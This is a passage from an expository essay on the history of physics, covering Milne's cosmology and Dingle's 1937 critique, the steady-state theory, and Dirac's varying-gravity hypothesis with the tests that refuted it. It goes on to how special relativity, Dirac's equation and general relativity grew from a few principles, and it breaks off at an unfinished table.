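Arthur Walker, a student of Milne's, reached the same result independently, and cosmologists still use this *Robertson–Walker metric* as their standard description of the universe. Physicists working with Einstein's general relativity already had the formula, but Robertson and Walker showed that it follows from symmetry without his equations for gravity. This is the best result to come out of Milne's programme, but his premises allow *R*(*t*) to be almost any function. Robertson wrote that finding it required an appeal to the empirical,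 for example by measuring how the light of other galaxies shifts towards the red.

Milne's own universe is the case in which *R* = *ct* and space is curved like Lobachevsky's. Milne insisted that space was Euclidean, but he and Robertson disagreed because they assigned times to distant events differently. For the flash that left at 4 billion years and returned at 9 billion, Milne took the ordinary average, 6.5 billion, as the time it reached the distant galaxy. Robertson took the square root of 4 × 9, or 6 billion, which is what a clock in that galaxy would read. Space is flat if we compare places at the same time by Milne's rule and curved if we use Robertson's.

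In general relativity, a universe that expands in this way contains no matter, since the gravity of any matter would slow the expansion. In 1934 the mathematician George McVittie thought that experiment was unlikely to decide between Milne's theory and Einstein's, and that the choice was almost entirely a matter of taste. Later evidence decided against Milne's. If atoms keep *t*-time, as Milne supposed, exploding stars whose light has stretched by half should look about a tenth brighter than they do. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, has its strongest spots about one degree across, which fits nearly flat space in Robertson's sense. In Milne's universe, regions of the same physical size would look more than a hundred times smaller.

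### Dingle's attack

Dingle made his name by applying spectroscopy to astronomy, as *Obituary Herbert Dingle* records, and became professor of natural philosophy at Imperial College London in 1937. On 8 May that year *Nature* published his article "Modern Aristotelianism", which attacked Milne, Eddington and Dirac. It opens by quoting the Royal Society's 1662 charter on promoting knowledge by experiments and Milne's sentence about deriving dynamics without experience, which the Society had just published. *Aristotelismo moderno* (2005) contains the full article in Portuguese.

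The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmology* quotes Dingle's main question, "Whether the foundation of science shall be observation or invention". He held that scientists should accept only general principles derived by induction from observation. He argued that cosmologists assumed the universe is the same everywhere only because there were too many alternatives to consider and the assumption made the mathematics manageable. He also wrote of delusions, traitors and a "paralysis of reason".

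*Nature* printed sixteen replies on 12 June, all but one in a special supplement. According to "Readers elaborate on fashion and truth, fact and theory" in *Physics Today*, they were split roughly equally for and against Dingle, not counting the three men he had attacked.

Milne compared physics to geometry. A geometer chooses axioms and proves theorems from them without measuring anything. Observation is needed only to find out whether anything in nature matches the axioms. He hoped physicists could reduce the unexplained facts to a bare description of what exists and derive all the laws from it. Otherwise, he wrote, we would have to believe in two creations, one of matter and another of laws for it to obey.

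The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys took Dingle's side. He observed that anyone can define an equilateral right-angled triangle in a plane, but no such triangle exists. So if a theory starts from definitions, somebody still has to show that the things defined exist, and only induction gives a reason to expect the theory to hold beyond the cases already checked. He thought that without induction Milne and Eddington "could not order their lives for a day". He also suspected that Milne's theory would make Mercury's orbit turn in the wrong direction.

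Norman Campbell, a physicist who wrote on scientific method, held that experimenters discover laws by induction, while theorists explain those laws by deducing them from ideas they find more acceptable. Theorists had once preferred mechanical models, and when these failed they turned to mathematical elegance. Campbell called the new work a laudable attempt at explanation and accused Dingle of confusing theories with laws.

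Gerald Whitrow, who worked with Milne, argued against Dingle that when Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves, Ptolemy's system accounted for everything astronomers could observe. Copernicus could offer only mathematical simplicity, so by Dingle's standard he should have kept quiet. McCrea thought that a true follower of Galileo would wait to see whether Milne's deductions agreed with observation, and would judge the theory by how few hypotheses it needed and how many phenomena it predicted.

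### Two questions in one

Dingle had confused where a hypothesis comes from with what justifies believing it. The philosopher George Dawes Hicks came close to saying so in one of the replies, when he noted that Aristotle himself had distinguished how we become aware of a general principle from the evidence that it is true.

Dingle was wrong about where hypotheses must come from. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin wrote that in discovering the laws of nature "foul means are perfectly fair". His example was James Clerk Maxwell, who guessed that light is electromagnetic because its speed matched a ratio between electric and magnetic units. Copernicus is another example, since a rule against hypotheses that go beyond the data would have stopped him.

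But Dingle was largely right about justification. Astronomers accepted Copernicus's system because of later evidence, including the phases of Venus, not because he had found it simple. Jeffreys gave a recent example. He had thought that gas near the Sun might be bending the starlight in eclipse photographs, so he estimated the amount of gas from its brightness. The gas could account for less than a hundredth of the effect. This made Einstein's explanation much stronger, yet Jeffreys complained that writers on relativity never mentioned it.

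Milne agreed that observation should test his theory, so Dingle's charge that he did not care about nature was unfair. But Milne also thought that a law deduced from axioms was more certain than one reached by induction. This does not follow, because a deduced law is only as certain as its axioms, and people need telescopes to learn whether the universe is the same everywhere, as Milne assumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Milne conceded to Dingle in a prize lecture published in 1943 that nobody could deduce all of physics without reference to phenomena.

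### The steady-state theory

In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed a stronger premise, the *perfect cosmological principle*, that the universe looks the same from every place and at every time. Bondi argued that if the universe changes, we have no reason to trust that the laws we discover here and now hold permanently. Fred Hoyle reached a similar theory in the same year by a different route.

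The stronger principle determines much more than Milne's did. If the universe always looks the same, the Hubble constant can never change, so *R*(*t*) must keep doubling in equal times. Space must also be flat, because the expansion would otherwise weaken its curvature. Since the galaxies are moving apart, new matter has to appear to keep the average density constant. At modern values this comes to about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, far too little to detect in a laboratory. The value of the Hubble constant still has to come from measurement.

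Bondi admired Milne's deductive method, but he also accepted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to disproof. He recommended the steady-state theory, which observations later refuted, because it was easier to disprove than its rivals.

Radio astronomers tested the steady-state theory by counting sources. A source twice as far away looks a quarter as bright, and a sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume. So if sources are spread evenly through an unchanging universe, a survey that detects objects a quarter as bright should find eight times as many. The theory predicts somewhat fewer, because the expansion further weakens the signals of distant sources. Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge announced a huge excess of faint sources in 1955, but many of these turned out to be errors. By 1961 better surveys had reduced the increase to about twelve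 times as many, which was still too high. Faint sources are mostly distant and we see them as they were long ago, so the universe must once have had more radio sources.

In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the microwave background, radiation that a hot early universe would leave behind and that the steady-state theory had not predicted. Bondi then gave up the theory, but Hoyle kept defending modified versions of it.

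### Milne's influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the strongest case for Milne's importance. It argues that his methods had triumphed by 1939, when the mathematician George Temple reviewed the whole field using light signals in place of rulers, and that the dispute helped make it respectable to start from bold hypotheses and test their consequences. Rebsdorf's *Milnes kosmofysik* (2000) similarly holds that Milne's ideas largely set the agenda for prewar debate about the concepts and methods of cosmology.

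Other historians accept that Milne's work was important but think it an exaggeration to say that his rationalism spread through cosmology. Some evidence supports them. Dąbek traces the method of testing bold hypotheses back to Poincaré, Pierre Duhem and Einstein, so cosmologists did not need to learn it from Milne. Robertson adopted Milne's use of clocks and light signals but relied on observation to determine the history of the expansion. Kinematic relativity attracted few followers. Bondi acknowledged a large debt to Milne, but he abandoned the theory he had built on Milne's ideas when observations went against it.

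## A law from large-number coincidences: Dirac's varying gravitation

In 1937 Paul Dirac, whose equation for the electron had inspired Eddington, proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages. He inferred this from a coincidence between very large numbers. Unlike Eddington, who had tried to calculate the constants of nature, Dirac predicted how fast one of them changes. Physicists have tested the prediction ever since, with fossils, spacecraft and lasers.

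### Three large numbers

A proton and an electron attract each other electrically and gravitationally. Both forces weaken as the square of the distance, so their ratio is the same at any distance. It equals *e*²/(*GmM*), or about 2.3 × 10³⁹, where *e* is the size of each particle's charge, *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, and *m* and *M* are the masses of the electron and the proton.

The age of the universe is also a large number when measured in a unit of time from atomic physics. Dirac used *e*²/(*mc*³), about 9.4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, which is roughly the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. Astronomers then thought the universe was 2 billion years old, or about 7 × 10³⁹ of these units. (Dirac printed 7 × 10³⁸, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.) He estimated that the universe contains about 10⁷⁸ protons, a number whose square root is 10³⁹.

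| Quantity | 1930s figures | Modern figures |
|---|---|---|
| Electric attraction divided by gravitational attraction | 2.3 × 10³⁹ | 2.3 × 10³⁹ |
| Age of the universe in atomic units | 7 × 10³⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Square root of the number of protons | 10³⁹ | 10⁴⁰ |

The match is loose, since the ratio of forces would be about 1,800 times larger for two electrons than for an electron and a proton, and about 1,800 times smaller for two protons. Using other atomic units of time would change the age by similar factors. Still, most dimensionless constants in atomic physics are within a few powers of ten of 1, so it is reasonable to ask why these numbers are all so large and so close together. Kragh notes that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made a similar comparison in 1919, using the radius of the universe instead of its age.

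### Why gravity would weaken

Dirac (1937), in *The Cosmological Constants*, thought that Eddington was probably right about the smaller numbers, such as 137, but that a number as enormous as 10³⁹ needed a different kind of explanation. He found one in the age of the universe, which is large because a long time has passed. If the ratio of the forces matches the age because of a deep connection, the two must grow together. When the age reaches 10⁵⁰ units, the ratio should also be about 10⁵⁰.

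Dirac generalised this into what physicists now call the *large numbers hypothesis*: a simple mathematical relation, with coefficients not far from 1, connects any two very large dimensionless numbers in nature. For the forces and the age *t*, the relation is

*e*²/(*GmM*) = *k* × *t*/(*e*²/*mc*³),

where *k* is a fixed number. If the charges, the masses and the speed of light stay the same, then *G* must be proportional to 1/*t*, and gravity halves each time the universe doubles in age. The hypothesis does not determine which quantity changes. Dirac chose *G*, but a changing charge would also preserve the relation.

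The number of protons should likewise grow as *t*². Dirac accepted this in 1937 and suggested that new matter might form inside stars. A year later he dropped the idea because it was hard to reconcile with the rest of physics.

### From a coincidence to a yearly rate

To predict how fast *G* falls, Dirac needed to know how the universe's age depends on the Hubble constant, *H*. In *A new basis for cosmology*, he applied his hypothesis to the density of matter as well and got an age shorter than 1/*H*, which is what the age would be if the galaxies had always moved at constant speed.

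Let *f* be the distance between two galaxies and *f*′ the speed at which it grows, so that *H* = *f*′/*f*. If no matter appears or disappears, the average density falls as 1/*f*³. In atomic units the reciprocals of *H* and the density are both very large numbers, so the hypothesis makes *H* and the density proportional. Then *f*′/*f* is proportional to 1/*f*³, so *f*²*f*′ is constant, *f*³ grows in proportion to *t*, and *H* = 1/(3*t*). Since *G* is proportional to 1/*t*, it changes by a fraction −1/*t*, or −3*H*, each year.

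Turyshev (2025), in *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter*, cites a Hubble constant of 68.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec. In Dirac's model, *G* should then fall by a fraction of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or about one part in five billion.

Dirac's derivation is short but relies on observation at several points. He openly used the recession of the galaxies and the measured density of matter. By his own figures, the density and the Hubble constant differed by a factor of about 200,000, which he attributed to unseen matter and the choice of atomic units.

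Dirac also acknowledged that his model made the universe too young. Its age, 1/(3*H*), came to only 700 million years, less than the Earth's age from radioactive dating. He suggested that radioactive decay might have been faster in the past. With the modern Hubble constant, the model gives an age of about 4.8 billion years, slightly more than the Earth's but far less than that of the oldest stars.

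Few physicists took up the theory. *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (Kragh, 2015) reports that Dirac's 1938 article had received only six citations by 1947. Eddington called the theory "unnecessarily complicated and fantastic".

### Teller's argument from fossils

In 1948 the physicist Edward Teller argued that stronger gravity in the past would have boiled the oceans. Barrow (2009), in *Varying Alpha*, gives the powers of *G* behind this argument. The Sun's brightness is proportional to *G*⁷, because stronger gravity squeezes the Sun and makes it burn faster. The radius of the Earth's orbit is proportional to 1/*G*, so the Earth would have been closer to the Sun. The sunlight reaching each square metre is proportional to the brightness divided by the radius squared, which gives *G*⁹. The Earth's temperature is proportional to the fourth root of this sunlight, or *G*^(9/4).

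Teller took the universe to be 2 billion years old. Two hundred million years ago it would have had nine tenths of its present age, and *G* would have been 11 per cent larger. The Sun would have been twice as bright and the Earth's average temperature about 92 degrees Celsius instead of 15, but fossils show that the seas were full of life at the time.

This argument depends heavily on the age of the universe. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, the same formula makes the Earth only about 10 degrees warmer 200 million years ago. Kramarovskii and Chechev (1971), in *Does the Charge of the Electron Vary*, made this objection using an age of 10 billion years, but pointed out that bacteria and seaweeds existed 3 billion years ago. For that date, the formula gives a temperature of about 230 degrees even if the universe is 13.8 billion years old.

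The formula also leaves out clouds and the atmosphere, and it assumes the Sun's mass has stayed the same. Norman (1985), in *Are Fundamental Constants Really Constant?*, reports a later calculation in which the product of *G* and the Sun's mass is constant, so the Sun's brightness hardly changes. Teller's argument was therefore strong evidence against Dirac's original model, but a different model could avoid it.

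### Attempts to rescue the hypothesis

In letters to George Gamow in 1967, Dirac tried to get round Teller's argument by suggesting that the Sun had gathered matter as it travelled round the galaxy. The Sun would then have been lighter in the past, and therefore dimmer, which could have offset the effect of stronger gravity on its brightness. Barrow calls this highly improbable, since the Sun would have had to gather just the right amount of matter.

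Gamow proposed in the same year that *G* is constant and that the square of the electron's charge grows in proportion to the age of the universe, *t*. The ratio of electric to gravitational force then still grows in proportion to *t*, but the Earth's temperature rises much less steeply going back in time. Other physicists refuted the proposal within months.

Freeman Dyson tested whether the charge changes over time by using rhenium-187, which decays into osmium-187 with a half-life of about 40 billion years. The energy released is a small difference between two large energies that depend on the charge. If the square of the charge had been smaller by one part in 10,000, the decay would have released about 60 per cent more energy and gone about four times as fast. Since the Earth still has rhenium-187, Dyson concluded that the square of the charge changes by less than 3 parts in 10¹³ a year,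 about 300 times less than the rate Gamow needed.

John Bahcall and Maarten Schmidt tested Gamow's idea more directly, with light that had left five galaxies about 2 billion years ago. The spacing of certain pairs of spectral lines depends on the fine-structure constant. If Gamow was right, the constant was about 0.8 of its present value when the light set out. They found 1.001 times the present value, with an uncertainty of 0.002.

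In 1974 Dirac returned to the idea that new matter is being created. If new particles appear evenly throughout space, Norman estimates that a volume of about two cubic miles would gain one a year, which nobody could detect. If they appear where matter already exists, each 10 billion protons and neutrons should gain about one a year. In 1969 experimenters looked for new hydrogen in mercury and found less than one atom a year for every 10¹⁵. But Dirac could answer that new matter would be of the same kind as the old, so mercury would produce more mercury.

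Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought he had found evidence for Dirac's hypothesis. He argued that weakening gravity had let the Earth expand, which split its crust into continents. In 1962 he wrote that knowledge of the Earth made the hypothesis "an established fact" (Kragh 2015, *Expanding Earth and declining gravity*). Within a decade most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, which explains the continents without expansion.

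### Timing the planets and the Moon

Measurements of orbits avoid most of the uncertainty about past climates. If *G* falls, an orbit widens by the same fraction, and its period grows by twice that fraction. *Fundamental constants* (2024) points out that observers compare the orbit with atomic clocks, so they have to assume that the constants of atomic physics stay the same during the experiment, which Dirac also assumed.

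Radar measurements of Mercury and Venus had shown by 1971 that *G* changes by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, which still allowed Dirac's rate. In 1981 Thomas Van Flandern used the times at which the Moon passed in front of stars to calculate a decrease of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. But tides also change the Moon's orbit, and their effect was too uncertain for his result to be convincing.

The Viking landers on Mars provided a much better test. Between 1976 and 1982 Ronald Hellings and his colleagues timed radio signals to the landers and back 1,136 times, measuring the distance to within about 10 metres. At Dirac's rate, Mars would have fallen about 6 kilometres behind its expected position in six years. The team used thousands of further measurements to separate this effect from others that can shift a planet. They found that *G* changes by less than one part in 10¹¹ a year, about a twentieth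 of Dirac's figure.

Pulsars, spinning neutron stars that send out very regular pulses, allow the same test outside the solar system. In 2019 Weiwei Zhu and colleagues published an analysis of a pulsar that orbits a white dwarf. Its orbit implied a change in *G* of (−0.1 ± 0.9) × 10⁻¹² per year.

The strictest direct test uses laser light reflected from the Moon. Dirac's rate would move the Moon away by about 8 centimetres a year, in addition to the 3.8 centimetres caused by tides. For a given percentage increase in distance, tides lengthen the month by one and a half times that percentage and weakening gravity by twice that percentage, so astronomers can tell the two effects apart. Biskupek, Müller and Torre (2020), in *Benefit of New High-Precision LLR Data for the Determination of Relativistic Parameters*, found a fractional change in the gravitational constant of (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵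 a year. This is consistent with no change, and Dirac's prediction is more than 20,000 standard errors away.

| Test | Yearly change in *G* |
|---|---|
| Dirac's prediction, with the modern Hubble constant | −2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Radar to Mercury and Venus (1971) | less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ either way |
| Viking landers (1983) | less than 10⁻¹¹ either way |
| Pulsar and white dwarf (2019) | (−0.1 ± 0.9) × 10⁻¹² |
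| Laser ranging to the Moon (2020) | (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Molli, Fienga and colleagues (2026), in *NovaMoon*, describe a station with a new laser reflector that the European Space Agency plans to launch to the Moon by the end of 2030. They expect it to improve tests of gravity and to be sensitive to possible changes in the fundamental constants. Le (2026), in *Probing Variations of Newton's Constant in Strong Gravitational Fields*, used the spectrum of a white dwarf to get a relative rate of change in *G* of (−0.014 ± 0.016) × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which looks about 600 times more precise than the lunar limit. But the spectrum tests whether the fine-structure constant varies, and Le converted the result into a limit on *G* by assuming that the two vary together. In Dirac's model *G* falls while the fine-structure constant stays the same, so this result cannot count against it.

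### Dicke's explanation

If *G* does not change, the coincidence needs another explanation, and the physicist Robert Dicke had offered one by 1961. Dirac had treated the present as a random moment in the universe's history. Dicke pointed out that physicists can exist only at certain times. Their bodies contain carbon and other elements made in stars, so at least some stars must have burned out before anyone could measure the age of the universe. Physicists probably also could not exist after most stars had gone cold.

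A simple calculation shows why this produces Dirac's coincidence. A star can shine only so brightly before the pressure of its light on electrons overcomes the pull of gravity on protons. Dividing the star's nuclear fuel by this maximum brightness gives the shortest time it can burn. In Dirac's atomic units, this time is

(2/3) × 0.007 × *e*²/(*GmM*),

where 0.007 is the fraction of hydrogen's mass that fusion turns into energy. The ratio of electric to gravitational force appears in the formula because it determines how much light a star needs to hold itself up. The result is about 10³⁷ units, or 3 million years, which is right for the heaviest stars. Stars like the Sun are much fainter for their mass and last about 10 billion years, or 3 × 10⁴⁰ units. Anyone living among such stars will therefore find that the age of the universe is within a few powers of ten of the ratio of forces, even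 if *G* never changes.

The number of protons then follows from ordinary cosmology. In general relativity, a nearly flat universe of age *t* contains roughly *c*³*t*/(*GM*) protons within the distance light can have travelled. That number equals the age in atomic units multiplied by the ratio of forces. If both are near 10⁴⁰, the number of protons must be near 10⁸⁰, so its size is not a further coincidence.

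Dicke's argument does not explain why the ratio of forces is so large. It also gives only a rough upper limit on the age of the universe, since small stars can burn for trillions of years. But Dirac's numbers agree only roughly, so a rough explanation is enough. Dirac replied in 1961 that he preferred his own hypothesis because it allowed life to continue for ever, but this preference is not evidence that *G* varies.

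Dicke did not rule out a changing *G* either. In the theory he published with Carl Brans in 1961, *G* falls by a fraction *H*/(1 + ω) each year in a simple flat universe, where ω must be determined by observation. They preferred ω = 6, which gives a rate about 20 times slower than Dirac's. From the lunar measurements, ω must now be at least about 3,000, and as ω grows the theory becomes indistinguishable from Einstein's. Brans and Dicke could keep their theory by raising ω, an adjustment Dirac could not make because his rate of −3*H* had no free parameter.

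### Deducing history from mathematics

In *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics*, a lecture given in Edinburgh, Dirac (1939) went much further than the large numbers hypothesis. Physicists usually describe the world with mathematical laws plus facts that the laws leave open, such as the initial arrangement of the universe and, in quantum mechanics, which of several possible outcomes is observed. Dirac found this division unsatisfactory and predicted that it would disappear. A person with complete knowledge of mathematics could then deduce every historical event, "even the most trivial ones".

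Dirac suggested that the universe's present age in atomic units, a whole number of about 10³⁹, might have properties that correspond to whatever is happening now. The history of the universe would then correspond to the sequence of whole numbers. He argued that the properties of such large numbers are complicated enough to match the world. Dirac's mathematician could work out the outcome of every battle and even the size of the Earth, which Eddington's imaginary intelligence could not. Dirac thought these deductions must be beyond human power, because life as we know it would be impossible if people could calculate the future.

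Even with unlimited mathematical ability, this person would need to know which number corresponds to the present. The age in atomic units increases by about 10²³ every second, so finding the right number requires knowing the age of the universe to about 40 digits, and astronomers know it to about three. The person would also need the rule that connects numbers with events, and Dirac said that physics would have to develop a long way to find it. Some rule can always match any list of events to the whole numbers, so a match would be informative only if the rule were simple and someone had fixed it before looking at the events.

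Dirac gave no such rule, so nobody could test the suggestion. His prediction about gravity could be tested, because he named the quantity that changes and derived its rate from the Hubble constant. He also published the age of 700 million years that seemed to contradict it. He was slower to accept the refutation, and was still proposing new versions of the theory in the 1970s. But other physicists could check whether the Moon was moving away 8 centimetres a year too fast without sharing his view of mathematics.

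## Principles that succeeded with little new data

Dirac's prediction about gravity failed, but his equation for the electron, published nine years earlier, had led him to predict a new particle, the positron, which experimenters found in 1932. Einstein worked out his two theories of relativity from a few general principles and very few new measurements, and both theories predicted effects that nobody had seen. These three cases are the best evidence that reasoning can get far ahead of observation.

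| Theory | What physicists already knew from observation | What the theory added |
|---|---|---|
| Special relativity (1905) | steady motion has no detectable effect; Maxwell's theory of electricity and light works | moving clocks run slow; mass is a form of energy |
| General relativity (1915) | all bodies fall alike; Newton's law holds for weak gravity; Mercury's orbit turns slightly too fast | an explanation of Mercury's orbit; the bending of starlight; gravitational waves |
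| Dirac's equation (1928) | quantum mechanics and special relativity work; electrons have spin | an explanation of spin; the positron |

### Principle theories

Einstein (1919), in *What Is the Theory of Relativity?*, called relativity a *principle theory*. Such a theory starts from general facts discovered by experience and works out conditions that every process must satisfy. A *constructive theory*, by contrast, builds up an explanation from simpler parts, as when physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules.

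Einstein's older example of a principle theory was thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that perpetual motion is impossible. Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from a boiler, does 30 units of work and releases 70 units of heat into a cold lake. If another engine could do 40 units of work with the same heat and release only 60, then 30 of its 40 units could drive the first engine backwards, taking 70 units of heat from the lake and returning 100 to the boiler. The boiler would end up as it began, and the pair could keep doing 10 units of work per cycle just by cooling the lake. Nobody has managed this, so physicists conclude that no engine of any design can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same temperatures.

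The argument rests on experience, although it looks like pure reason because it applies to engines that nobody has built yet. A ship that runs on the heat of the sea is not a contradiction. People believe it is impossible because every attempt at something like it has failed.

Such a principle can also be false. Until 1956 most physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process could happen too. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, which causes some radioactive decays. Within months Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up cobalt nuclei in a magnetic field and found that they emitted more electrons in one direction than the other, a preference that would be reversed in the mirror image.

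### Special relativity

Einstein's first principle in 1905 was that the laws of physics are the same for all observers who move steadily in a straight line. Huygens had applied it to collisions, and electricity seemed to obey it too, since moving a magnet towards a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil towards the magnet. The second principle was that light crosses empty space at the same speed however fast its source is moving. Einstein wrote in 1919 that physicists trusted this because the electrical theory of Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz had been so successful.

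Historians disagree about how much Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether influenced Einstein. He later said that two older results had been enough: Fizeau's experiment with flowing water, and the aberration of starlight, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars.

The two principles lead quickly to a surprising result. Imagine a clock in which a flash of light travels between two mirrors a distance *d* apart. If the clock is at rest, each crossing takes *d*/*c*. If it moves sideways at speed *v*, people on the ground see the light follow a slanting path. During a crossing that takes time *t*, the light covers a distance *ct* while the clock moves *vt*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

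(*ct*)² = *d*² + (*vt*)², so *t* = (*d*/*c*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, each tick of the clock takes 1.25 times as long. A wristwatch travelling with it must slow by the same factor, because otherwise its owner could detect steady motion by comparing the two. In the 1970s physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, kept muons circulating at 99.94 per cent of the speed of light. These muons lasted about 29 times as long as muons at rest, as the formula predicts.

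In 1910 the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski showed from the first principle alone that if space and time are the same everywhere and in every direction, the rule for combining speeds must have the form (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*K*²), where *K* is a speed on which all observers agree. Speeds simply add if *K* is infinite, as Kant thought he had proved, and the rule is Einstein's if *K* is the speed of light. Ignatowski's argument reduces the choice to one number, which only observation can supply.

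### Dirac's equation

Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity. If the speed of light is 1, relativity relates a particle's energy *E* to its momentum *p* and mass *m* by *E*² = *p*² + *m*². An equation based directly on these squares already existed, but it seemed to give some events a negative probability. Dirac thought he could avoid this with an equation in which *E* was not squared, so he tried

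*E* = *ap* + *bm*.

Squaring the right side gives *a*²*p*² + (*ab* + *ba*)*pm* + *b*²*m*². To match the relation from relativity, *a*² and *b*² must both be 1 and *ab* + *ba* must be 0. No ordinary numbers meet these conditions, but square arrays of numbers can. Dirac needed four of these arrays for three-dimensional space, and Eddington later used their algebra to get 136. Each array needs at least four rows and columns, so the electron's wave had to have four parts.

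Two of the four parts of the wave function in Dirac's equation correspond to the two directions of the electron's spin. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit had proposed spin in 1925 to explain details of atomic spectra, and physicists had been adding it to their equations as a separate assumption. They also had to assume that the electron's spin makes it twice as strong a magnet as the same amount of ordinary rotation would. Dirac's equation gave both the spin and the factor of 2 without either assumption.

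The other two parts describe electrons with negative energy. Dirac suggested that nearly all the negative-energy states are full, and that an empty one would behave like a positively charged particle. At first he identified these holes with protons, the only positive particles then known. Weyl and others objected that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and in 1931 Dirac instead predicted a new particle. On 2 August 1932 Carl Anderson photographed the track of a cosmic-ray particle that was about as light as an electron but curved the opposite way in a magnetic field. He was not looking for Dirac's particle, so the prediction did not influence what he saw.

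But quantum mechanics and relativity also allow equations other than Dirac's. In 1934 Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that the older Klein-Gordon equation makes sense if its negative values describe electric charge instead of probability. It applies to particles without spin, such as the pion, which physicists discovered in 1947. Physicists therefore need experiments to determine which equation a particle obeys.

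The proton has the same spin as the electron, so if it were a simple particle described by Dirac's equation, its magnetic moment would be 1 nuclear magneton. In 1933 Otto Stern's group measured about 2.5, and the modern value is 2.79. The prediction failed because the proton is made of quarks, which nobody could have deduced from the two principles.

### General relativity

In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. If the two are always in proportion, all bodies fall at the same rate. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reports that Newton confirmed this proportionality to one part in a thousand with pendulums, Laplace to one in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to one in a billion. Eötvös hung a beam from a thin wire, with weights of different materials at its ends. Gravity pulls the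 weights in proportion to their gravitational mass, while the Earth's rotation tends to throw them outwards in proportion to their inertial mass. If the ratio had differed between the materials, the wire would have twisted.

Newton had no explanation for this proportion, and in 1907 Einstein took it as a clue. In a falling lift, everything floats as it would far from any planet. In a rocket accelerating in empty space, everything presses towards the floor as it does on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small enough lift or rocket can distinguish gravity from acceleration. *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories* (Norton, 2005) quotes his recollection that he had not seriously doubted the proportion was exact, although he thought he had learned of Eötvös's experiments only later.

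Einstein also required that his equations for gravity agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak, conserve energy and momentum, and keep the same form however one labels places and times. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations close to the right ones in 1912 and 1913, but rejected them because they seemed to conflict with Newton's law. Einstein had wrongly assumed that space must be exactly flat wherever gravity is weak. The equations they published in 1913 met the first two of these requirements, but did not keep the same form for every way of labelling places and times.

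Mercury's orbit provided a test. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around it. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this movement per century, but astronomers had measured 43 more. Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune, suggested that another unseen planet was responsible, but nobody found one. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the extra movement from the 1913 equations. Their calculation contained an error, according to *Genesis of general relativity* (2016). *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) gives the prediction of the 1913 equations as 18 arcseconds.

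In September 1915 Einstein found that his equations did not even work in a rotating coordinate system. He went back to the mathematics he had abandoned, and published corrections almost weekly in November while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem. On 18 November he presented a new calculation for Mercury. Each orbit turns by an angle of

6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how far it is from a circle. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

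Einstein had no number he could adjust to get this result, but he knew the answer in advance. He also listed the figure of 18 arcseconds per century among his reasons for giving up the 1913 equations. Mercury's orbit therefore helped him reject a wrong theory as well as confirm the right one.

Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations, so he must have made a creative leap to its axioms. Einstein did have few new data, but he required the theory to agree with Newton's law and special relativity, and through them he drew on two centuries of astronomy and decades of experiments on light and electricity.

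### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed another relativistic theory of gravity between 1912 and 1914. His theory describes gravity with one number at each point (a *scalar*), as Newton's does, while Einstein's uses ten. It is a useful comparison because it satisfied most of the same principles as Einstein's theory and was simpler.

Einstein at first thought he could rule out scalar theories of gravity by argument. In 1913 he imagined light trapped in a box with mirrored walls. In a scalar theory, the light itself has no weight, but it adds weight to the box by pushing on the walls. Suppose someone lowers the light in a closed box, where it pushes on three pairs of walls, and then raises it between two sliding mirrors in a fixed shaft. Only one moving pair is now under stress, so raising the light takes a third of the energy that lowering it released.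 Repeating this cycle would produce unlimited energy. But the argument fails if gravity changes the lengths of bodies, and Nordström included this effect in the next version of his theory.

In *What is (not) wrong with scalar gravity?*, Giulini concludes that neither Einstein's argument about energy nor his argument about falling bodies justified rejecting scalar gravity in advance. He finds a scalar theory internally consistent, though it conflicts with later experiments. Deruelle (2011), in *Nordström's scalar theory of gravity and the equivalence principle*, writes that Nordström's is the only theory besides general relativity in which inertial and gravitational mass stay equal even counting the energy of gravity itself.

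In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker rewrote Nordström's theory as *R* = *kT*, where *R* is a measure of the curvature of spacetime, *T* depends on the matter present and *k* is a constant. They assumed that there are coordinates in which light always has the same speed, and said that the theory then followed from "purely formal considerations". In a letter that January, Einstein admitted that Nordström's theory was more natural than his own, although he still had confidence in his. He did not find the equations of general relativity until more than a year later.

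| Theory | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
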